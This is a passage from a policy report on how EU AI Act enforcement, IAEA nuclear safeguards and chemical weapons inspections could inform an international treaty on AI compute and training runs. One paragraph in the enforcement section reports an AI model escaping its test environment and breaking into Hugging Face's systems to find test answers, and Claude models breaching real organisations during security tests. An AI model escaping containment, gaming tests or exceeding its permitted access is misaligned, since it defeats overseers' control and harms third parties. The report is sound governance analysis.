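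Rival states would be unlikely to offer each other access like this, since an evaluator could copy the model by copying its weights. Even the EU could have trouble getting such access from American developers. If the US government repeated its June 2026 order, which cut off all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the developer could not easily obey both the US and the EU.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw, or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. The American order in June had much the same effect, but the European conditions are public. A developer facing a fine receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond.

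Fines for model developers can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. However, none of these provisions expressly lets the Commission forbid a training run, so the Union would probably need a new law to carry out a treaty that capped training.

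### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI), dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

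The requests followed incidents over the summer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for test answers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

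As of early December, the only publicly known enforcement is questions to companies. No fine, recall or completed model evaluation has become public. Help Net Security quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as with earlier EU digital laws.

The AI Office is also trying to depend less on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Company insiders can already send the Office anonymous reports in any EU language, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its developer. But a deep evaluation of a frontier model takes specialists and computing power, and the Omnibus requires the Union to give the Office "adequate resources" without naming a sum. The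 Office's strongest investigative power will remain untested until it completes such an evaluation.

### What member states must do, and what they kept

The AI Act binds companies directly, so national parliaments do not have to write its main duties into national law. Member states must still designate and fund authorities, name a single point of contact, and set penalties for breaches by companies under national supervision. By 2 August 2027, each must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies can try out new AI under supervision.

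The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites delays in setting up national authorities and in preparing technical standards. A treaty body should expect worse delays, because international agencies, unlike the Commission, usually can't take a member state to court for neglecting its duties.

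Members must also help the AI Office with inspections, and the Omnibus describes this cooperation in enough detail to serve as a draft for a treaty. The Office informs the national authority before a visit. Office officials may then enter the company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help, calling the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection is needed or demand the Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule whether the Office's decision was lawful.

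This procedure lets foreign officials enter a private building without bypassing local courts, a problem any international inspectorate would face. The power covers AI systems under the Office's authority, such as a developer's own chatbot, but not models as such. It also applies only within the Union, so the Office could search a developer's Dublin branch but not its data centre in Texas.

Member states kept national security and defence for themselves. The Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*) bases the exclusion partly on the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states. For military uses, it also cites public international law as the more appropriate framework.

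The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company that sells a model to both an army and the public must still follow the rules for its civilian business. But a defence ministry that trained a model with 10²⁷ operations purely for military use would not have to notify Brussels. EU law therefore has the same gap as American and Chinese law. The preamble indicates where the missing rules should come from, but the only binding AI treaty so far also leaves out national security.

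### How much a treaty body could copy

The AI Office relies on three things that an international AI body would probably lack. The first is law that applies directly in every member state. A treaty body would have to wait for each state to pass implementing legislation, and might get dozens of different versions. The Union also postponed the high-risk rules for all 27 members with a single regulation, which entered into force 19 days after its adoption. Treaty amendments usually need the consent of each state they bind.

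The second is a court with power over both levels. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines the Office imposes. Companies can appeal to it, and governments know it can stop the Office from exceeding its powers. An arbitration panel could do some of this for a treaty, if the great powers accepted its rulings.

The third difference is funding. The Office draws on the EU budget, and it can recover the cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules for AI systems. An international agency would depend on its members' contributions, and a large member that disliked an inspection could withhold its own.

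The EU's control over market access transfers better to an international agreement. The Commission has no authority over an American company's headquarters, yet it can shut the company's model out of the European market. States that joined an AI agreement could do the same to developers from countries that stayed outside, which is the kind of pressure jurisdictional certification relies on.

The analogy is weakest on who is supervised, because the AI Office checks companies. In some cases it may examine a public authority's AI system together with the national authority, but it does not verify that a member government respects a limit on its own most powerful models. Euratom, the European nuclear community, is a closer precedent within EU law because its inspectors check civil nuclear material inside member states. The AI Act is good evidence that states can share the regulation of developers,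 but it provides almost no evidence about whether a government would let outsiders examine a security project.

Even information about companies would not pass automatically to an international body. The Office may use what it learns from investigating AI systems only for the purposes of the Act, and the Commission must protect business secrets in formal proceedings against model developers. The EU would need a legal basis to share such files abroad, as would California and China.

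### Who would sign an AI treaty for Europe

An AI treaty could require signatures from the Union, its members or both, because each can promise only what it has the power to deliver. The existing example is the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a separate body from the EU. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, approved the convention on the Union's behalf in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026).

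The decision gives the Union sole power to join the convention. Its reasoning is that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, so joining could affect common EU rules, and the EU treaties allow only the Union to conclude agreements that could do that. France and Germany are therefore not parties in their own right. The Union carries out the convention through the AI Act and other EU laws that were in place before the treaty obligation.

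The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one, from the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. Since EU countries are not joining for now, the three must come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

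The 27 member states could still join the convention themselves, depending on how votes are allocated. The Union wants 27 votes in the body that will oversee the convention, one for each member state. If all 21 signatories ratified, the Union would have more votes than the other 20 parties combined, so they have reason to object. If the Union doesn't get the 27 votes, the Commission must, under the decision, propose that member states join alongside it.

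National security is a stronger reason for both the Union and its member states to join a future treaty. Under the decision, the Commission must take no position on national security uses of AI when the parties to the convention meet, and the division of powers under later AI agreements is to be settled case by case. An agreement that required states to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, including military ones, would probably need signatures from member states, to cover runs by their defence ministries, and from the Union, because its AI Office supervises companies' models.

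If the Union and its member states both joined the treaty, it would be what lawyers call a mixed agreement. The AI Office could collect declarations from companies while each government declared its own military runs. An international body might then deal with 28 counterparts in Europe, the Union and its 27 member states, and the other parties would want a written statement of which is responsible for what. Otherwise the Union and a member state could each blame the other for a missing declaration.

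## Nuclear safeguards: national accounts checked by international inspectors

Since the 1960s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have visited civilian nuclear plants to check what governments report about them. Their main legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards. The IAEA tests whether a government's own accounts are true and depends on that government to keep them, whereas the EU's AI Office supervises companies.

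### The state keeps the accounts

The rules come from INFCIRC/153, a 1972 model agreement reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs its own version, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, with small exemptions.

Under paragraph 7, the state must run a national system to account for and control nuclear material. The IAEA must verify that system's findings, including by taking independent measurements. It must also make full use of the national system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

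Nuclear safeguards are a working example of integrating national rules with international verification. Domestic law requires plant operators to weigh their nuclear material, record it and report it to a national authority, and the government is accountable to the IAEA for the figures.

A state with a good national system can also receive fewer inspections. When the IAEA decides how often to visit, it considers how promptly the state reports, how well the reports match the IAEA's own measurements, and how independent the plant operators are of the national accounting system. An AI treaty could offer the same incentive. Haydn Belfield's proposed agency would also audit national regulation, in its case of AI.

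INFCIRC/153 makes several concessions to secrecy that data centre owners would probably want too. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs. It can study especially sensitive plant designs on the state's premises, without taking a copy away. The state can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the others. If it repeatedly rejects inspectors, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors.

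### From plant records to the Security Council

A plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium might ship 400 kg of it a year. The state divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones small enough for the operator to measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator records each movement and keeps the records for at least five years. The state reports changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking.

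Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice before a routine visit to a plant like this and a week's notice at less sensitive ones, though they can make some visits unannounced. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, measure material, take samples and check the instruments. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. For this plant, the agreement caps routine inspection at 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days a year, so the owner knows the maximum burden in advance. Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium would have a cap only twice as high.

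The IAEA then compares its findings with the state's and reports how much material is unaccounted for, with the margin of error. If the state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, including access to other locations. It needs the state's agreement for the extra access, although the IAEA's Board can call on the state to act without delay when the matter is urgent. The IAEA starts this procedure itself, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty another member state requests a challenge inspection.

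If the Board finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, it can report the state to the UN Security Council without proving that the state is building a bomb. The Board must give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it, but the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. AI negotiators would do well to copy this rule, because a government that hides a training run will also hide the evidence inspectors would need to prove it took place.

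### A material balance in numbers

The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot exclude that someone could make a bomb. A year's accounts for the fuel plant, with invented figures, might look like this:

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 |
| Received | + 421 |
| Shipped | − 400 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 121 |
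| Closing stock as measured | 120 |
| Material unaccounted for | 1 |

The missing kilogram could be powder stuck in pipes or measurement error rather than theft. If the measurements in this balance have a combined standard error of 1 kg, about a third of such balances will show a gap of at least 1 kg in either direction even when nobody has taken any material. A gap of 9 kg would exceed a significant quantity and be far too large for measurement error to explain.

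A dishonest state would try to make the books balance. Suppose the closing stock is recorded as 60 cans of 2 kg each, but the state has replaced the contents of four cans with something else. The paperwork still shows 120 kg, so auditing it would never reveal the theft, and inspectors need to measure the material independently. If they measure 20 cans picked at random, they have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. With 30 cans, the chance rises to 94 per cent.

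Accounting works less well in very large plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. So the IAEA has to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits in these plants.

### Euratom and ABACC

Some states share a regional inspectorate. Euratom had its own inspectors before the NPT existed, and its members did not want a second set doing the same work. Under an agreement that took effect in 1977, operators in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states report to the European Commission, and the Commission reports to the IAEA. Both bodies still sent inspectors, and their work overlapped. In 1992 they agreed on the New Partnership Approach, under which they share equipment and laboratories and send one inspector where one is enough. The IAEA cut its inspection work in these countries but still draws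 its own conclusions.

The AI Office could play the same part for AI declarations, though Euratom's safeguards, like the AI Act, do not extend to defence.

Argentina and Brazil created their joint agency, ABACC, in 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The IAEA also checks both countries under a four-party agreement, coordinating its visits with ABACC but reaching its own conclusions. The United States and China could find this a useful model for AI, since each would see the other's facilities for itself and a third party would reassure everyone else. Argentina and Brazil had an easier task, though, because they had already begun to reconcile and neither had to give up a weapon or a commercial lead.

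### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The accounting system had a serious gap because it could not show whether a state had material it never declared, even when all the declared material was accounted for. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at a site they had been visiting. Routine inspections had given them access only to agreed points in declared plants.

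The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a second agreement that a state can add to the first. The aim, according to an IAEA booklet on the reform, was to give credible assurance that states had no undeclared material or activities, as well as assurance about declared material. The state must describe its uranium mines, its fuel research, every building on its nuclear sites, its exports of specialised equipment and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or normally two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere, since tiny particles can reveal past work with uranium. "Managed access" lets the state protect information such as commercial secrets, provided that inspectors can still find out what they need to know.

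The Board can also amend the protocol's lists of activities and equipment, on the advice of experts, to keep up with technology. Changes take effect four months later without a new round of ratifications. Similarly, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold.

Inspectors also map the routes each state could take to a bomb, estimate how long each route would take, and concentrate on the short ones and those that use the most sensitive material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 45 states have a plan based on the refined version of this method, and that for almost all states the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. For AI, the routes might include smuggled chips, a secret data centre, or a declared one whose operators lie about its work.

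According to the same report, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 had Additional Protocols as of 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia brought both into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which raises the totals to at least 193 and 146. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists only two other states, Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan, as having no comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024.

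The states in these totals face very different levels of scrutiny. In 2025, 99 states with little or no nuclear material had a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most routine duties. Thirteen still used an old version that leaves the IAEA unable to draw any conclusion about them. An AI treaty would probably need a similar light version for countries with few advanced chips, but the lesson from the nuclear case is that even they should file a first declaration.

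The IAEA's strongest finding is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the European Union, 75 states have this finding, and the IAEA is still evaluating another 63 that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can confirm only that the material a state has declared remains in peaceful use.

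### The nuclear powers volunteer

The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards. Instead, each has made a "voluntary offer" that lists civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The states can keep military sites off the list. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

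The Additional Protocol also treats states unequally. A state with a comprehensive agreement that joins the protocol must accept every measure in the model text, but a nuclear-weapon state chooses the measures it considers useful. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear security, says the protocols of the five powers and India "vary significantly". This inequality causes resentment, and Hiroshima for Peace quotes the objection that non-nuclear states should not have to accept further commitments while the nuclear powers fail to disarm. It also cites a 2023 resolution of the IAEA's members that calls joining the protocol a sovereign decision.

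The NPT does not require the United States and China, as nuclear-weapon states, to accept inspections, so an AI agreement modeled on it would exempt the countries that matter most. The exemption was workable in the NPT because the treaty was meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. An agreement to limit the largest training runs would have to bind the leading AI countries first, and IAEA practice offers little evidence that they would accept full inspection at home.

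Under INFCIRC/153, a state without nuclear weapons may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor. It must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of this material but need not reveal anything classified about the use. A government could similarly declare how many chips its defence ministry has without saying what they compute. The exemption would be riskier for AI, however, because a military data centre could train the kind of model that the AI treaty forbids.

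### When a state refuses

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the IAEA soon found that the country's account of its plutonium did not fit the chemical evidence. The IAEA requested a special inspection of two waste sites in 1993. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994 but stayed in the NPT, and a deal with the United States froze its plutonium plants for eight years. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

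In this case, the accounting let inspectors catch a false declaration within months, but they could not make the state open the sites. The safeguards agreement also lasts only as long as the state remains in the NPT, which it can leave on three months' notice. An AI treaty with the same exit clause would let a state import chips while complying with the treaty, then leave and keep them. The IAEA's 1960s rules for supplied equipment recommended that checks continue on material a state produces with that equipment. Chip exporters could attach a similar condition to sales as a partial remedy.

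Iran remains in the NPT but has shut inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that Iran agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September and cancelled them ten weeks later. American and Israeli attacks resumed in February 2026.

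Because of its earlier accounting, the IAEA knows quite precisely how much enriched uranium it has lost track of in Iran. It estimates that just before the 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock could be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

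On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote came 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three earlier times the Board put off the referral, although the IAEA's statute says it "shall" report non-compliance. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can veto it. The Council did impose sanctions after the previous referral, in 2006.

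IAEA inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in June and September 2026 but have not returned to the bombed sites. The agency said in a report of 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It has never inspected a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended. He suspected that the request for inspections was meant to show how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire*, 2026).

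Vetoes would be an even greater problem for AI, since the United States and China could each block any Security Council action against itself. Iran's case also gives governments a new reason to hesitate before declaring their data centres. Iran had opened declared facilities to inspectors, and two other states later bombed some of them. Even if the attackers did not use IAEA information, a government deciding whether to publish the location of its largest AI site will notice what happened.

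### Safety stays national

Safeguards are meant to stop governments from making bombs, while nuclear safety is about preventing accidents. National regulators license reactors, set technical limits and order shutdowns. The IAEA publishes safety standards, reviews national systems on request and, according to a 2025 IAEA report, helps countries build their safety infrastructure and regulation. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires governments to report to one another and answer questions, but it does not provide for inspectors. States did not hand reactor licensing to an international body even after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread fallout across Europe.

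Most of the AI rules in California, New York and Brussels resemble nuclear safety rules, because they deal with risk assessments, incidents and security at individual companies. Counting chips and checking declared training runs is closer to nuclear safeguards. An AI treaty could follow the same division, leaving model testing to national institutes and sending international inspectors only to verify chips and training runs. The division would be less clear than in the nuclear case, because poor safety at a reactor does not bring a country closer to a bomb, while a very capable model that escapes its developer's control could be both a safety failure and a breach of an international limit.

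### Does the nuclear model fit AI?

Critics have often called the "IAEA for AI" analogy unworkable. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, for instance, titled their 2024 essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) notes that such objections usually concern broad differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states, and instead examines the IAEA's individual tools.

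Chips are easier to count than plutonium. They don't leave residue in pipes, and each can carry its own serial number, so an honest state's inventory should balance exactly. Inspectors can also rely on random samples. If a state has removed a tenth of the 32,000 chips it declared at a data centre, checking 30 randomly chosen positions gives inspectors a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. As in Iraq, these checks would reveal what is missing from a declared site but not a secret site with undeclared chips.

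A significant quantity is much harder to define for chips than for plutonium. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and that amount stays the same from year to year. A tenth as many chips can do the same training in ten times as long, so the dangerous number of chips depends on how long they run undetected. That number also falls as training methods improve, so an AI agency would have to keep revising its threshold.

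Timing is another difficulty. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, because turning the metal into a weapon takes time. A monthly count of chips would miss a data centre's switch from running models for customers to training them, so inspectors would need continuous evidence of how the chips are being used.

The critics' case is strongest on software. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would with stolen plutonium. Inspectors also cannot weigh a model's abilities as they can weigh nuclear material. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but when they find none, the testers may only have asked in the wrong way. The nuclear method therefore suits a treaty that limits chips and training runs far better than one that limits capabilities or the spread of finished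 models.

Krawec goes through 24 IAEA tools, looks for an AI equivalent of each and considers whether it is technically, institutionally and politically feasible, and how soon. Three of them illustrate the range:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and similar information | High |
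| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as compute use and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware | Low |

The open-source database would transfer best to AI because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, images and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. It is useful to the IAEA because analysts can compare open sources with what the state declared and what inspectors measured. Without declarations or inspections, researchers would have little to compare an AI database with.

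Voluntary reports have a similar weakness, since a developer can leave out whatever looks bad. Krawec suggests that companies might disclose more to avoid stricter laws. That is plausible, but the disclosures would still be unchecked.

The hardware inventory would be the most useful of the three for a compute treaty, but Krawec rates it lowest because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. That rating is too pessimistic if national governments collect the inventory first. In Krawec's version, companies report directly to an international authority. Under INFCIRC/153, operators report to their own government, which can legally compel them, and only the government reports abroad. The United States, China and the EU could each require data centres to file confidential hardware inventories now, before any treaty exists. If they agreed on a common format and had their own officials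 check the counts, an international inspectorate would later have national accounts to verify.

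## Chemical weapons: duties to legislate, declare and admit inspectors

The chemical industry already has a system like the one data centres would need. Private plants report to their own governments, and an international inspectorate checks the reports. The legal basis is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans all chemical weapons and has been in force since April 1997. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ink, medicine or pesticide, so OPCW inspectors have to visit ordinary companies that have done nothing wrong, and they depend on national law for access.

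### The duties, article by article

| Article | At home, the state | Abroad, the state |
|---|---|---|
| VI | Makes sure that toxic chemicals serve only peaceful purposes | Declares sites above set quantities and accepts routine inspections |
| VII | Bans and punishes whatever the convention forbids | Names a national authority and reports its laws to the OPCW |
| IX | Opens a suspected site to inspectors | Answers other members' questions within ten days and accepts challenge inspections |

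Under OPCW's *Article VII*, a state must use its criminal law to forbid companies and individuals under its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and it must apply the ban to its citizens abroad. A similar clause in an AI treaty would oblige a country to prosecute its own engineers for an illegal training run in a foreign data centre.

The convention's ban depends on what a chemical is used for, so it also covers chemicals missing from the convention's lists, called schedules. In February 2026 five European governments announced that epibatidine, an unlisted toxin first found in a frog, had killed the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The head of the OPCW replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).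 The schedules mainly determine which sites a state must declare and how closely inspectors watch them. An AI treaty could likewise use a training compute threshold to trigger inspections, without making dangerous projects below the threshold legal.

### One plant, from company report to inspection

Imagine a British plant that uses 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes from which a chemist can also make mustard gas. It belongs to Schedule 2, the list for chemicals with limited commercial use. The thresholds and notice periods come from British guidance for companies:

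| Category | Declare above | Inspect above | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (nerve agents and the like) | Any production facility | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 (former weapons with large industrial uses) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
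| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The limits for thiodiglycol are 1 tonne and 10 tonnes, so this plant exceeds both. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires the company to report its figures to the UK National Authority, an office in the energy department, through a secure online database. The authority combines them with other companies' reports and sends the national declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the year's end. It also sends a forecast for each year at least 60 days before it begins, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

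The OPCW chooses which sites to inspect with an algorithm that weighs the risk a plant poses and the time since the last visit. According to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the authority telephones the company as soon as the OPCW gives notice. Two to four inspectors land at an agreed airport, where British officials check their passports and equipment. Usually two officials and a scientist from the government's defence laboratory escort them to the plant.

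The company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the plant and go through its records to check whether the declared figures are right, whether anyone is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and whether any listed chemical is being put to a forbidden use. They may also take samples. The escorts keep the inspectors within their mandate and help the company protect its secrets. A British Schedule 2 site can expect such a visit every three or four years.

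If the plant used only 5 tonnes, it would still have to declare but would not face routine inspection. At half a tonne, its consumption would appear only in the national total. The Schedule 2 declaration thresholds are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds (UK National Authority, 2025). An AI treaty could use the same ratio with existing thresholds, by requiring states to declare training runs above 10²⁵ operations (the EU's threshold) and admit inspectors to those above 10²⁶ (California's).

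The national authority does far more of the checking than the OPCW. The British office deals with about 350 organisations a year, while the OPCW carried out five inspections in the country in 2025. Three of those were at producers of other organic chemicals, or about one in 22 of the 66 organisations that filed declarations in that category. AI inspectors could inspect a larger share of sites, because far fewer data centres than chemical plants are large enough to matter.

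### Who has passed the laws

By November 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 131 members had comprehensive implementing legislation and 62, almost a third, had partial laws or none, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). In July 2025, 130 members had comprehensive legislation, 36 had partial laws, and 27 had passed none or reported none, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). This count relies on governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 answered that year's request for an update.

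By contrast, 192 of the 193 members have named a national authority. Naming an office is much easier than passing a criminal statute, but without the statute the office may have no power to demand a company's figures. Adoption of the basic legal measures is also uneven. OPCW (2024) counted 149 states with complete penalties for chemical weapons offences but only 131 whose laws fully covered offences committed abroad.

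An AI treaty could reduce this problem by requiring states to pass the necessary laws before they receive the treaty's benefits. For example, a state that wanted to import advanced chips under the treaty would first have to show that it could legally compel the chips' owners to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, admits members first and then encourages them to legislate through model laws, workshops and reminders.

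The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at other chemical plants. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned in March 2026 that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several member states might make the 2026 plan impossible. Late payments by members, including major contributors, also forced the OPCW to use up its reserve fund in October 2025. The fund covers about five weeks of work at most.

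### The inspection nobody has requested

Inspectors make routine visits only to declared sites. *Article IX*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows challenge inspections anywhere in a member's territory, but only another member can request one.

The requesting state sends its reasons and evidence to the Director-General and the 41-member Executive Council. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which has never come into force, an inspection would go ahead only if 30 of 51 council members voted for it. The chemical rule would suit an AI treaty better, because a leading AI power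 would find it easier to persuade a few friends to withhold their votes than to win over three-quarters of a council.

The deadlines after the request come from US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

- At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, the accused state learns which site they want to see.
- Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
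- Within 36 hours, it must have brought the inspectors to the perimeter.
- Within 108 hours, it must let them in, even if the two sides are still arguing about where the perimeter runs.

With the minimum notice, an accused state can therefore keep inspectors out for 120 hours after it hears of the request. Declared sites generally have to open sooner. Inspectors then have up to 84 hours inside. Under managed access, the state can cover equipment or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever they were not shown is unrelated to the suspected violation.

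The UK National Authority's guide, in a version that dates from 2023 or later, records that no member has ever initiated or received a challenge inspection. Members have nonetheless suspected each other of violations. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested a challenge inspection. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* of November 2026, Britain calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention and accuses it of poisonings with nerve agents and of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. As a next step, Britain proposes that the OPCW identify those responsible in Ukraine.

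Much of the reluctance comes from the rules. An accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an agent or a satellite's capabilities. The accused has days to remove evidence, and a visit that finds nothing would look like an acquittal. The Council can also consider making the accuser pay for the inspection if the request was abusive. Any government that sends inspectors into a rival's military sites can also expect a retaliatory request.

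Members also have less confrontational options. Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the convention's clarification procedure to ask about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan in 2025, and this led to a dialogue under the Council's supervision. Ukraine invited the OPCW to help identify chemicals from its own battlefields. Both options depend on the cooperation of the state that controls the site.

Member states have held back from requesting challenge inspections, but the OPCW still prepares for them. The Council's July 2025 agenda included a report on the OPCW's readiness to carry one out (OPCW, 2025), and Britain and other members have held practice inspections. The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. If an AI treaty relied on accusations by member states, the United States and China would probably show the same restraint toward each other, so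 the treaty's inspectorate should be able to request access itself, as the IAEA can.

### How American law narrows the duty

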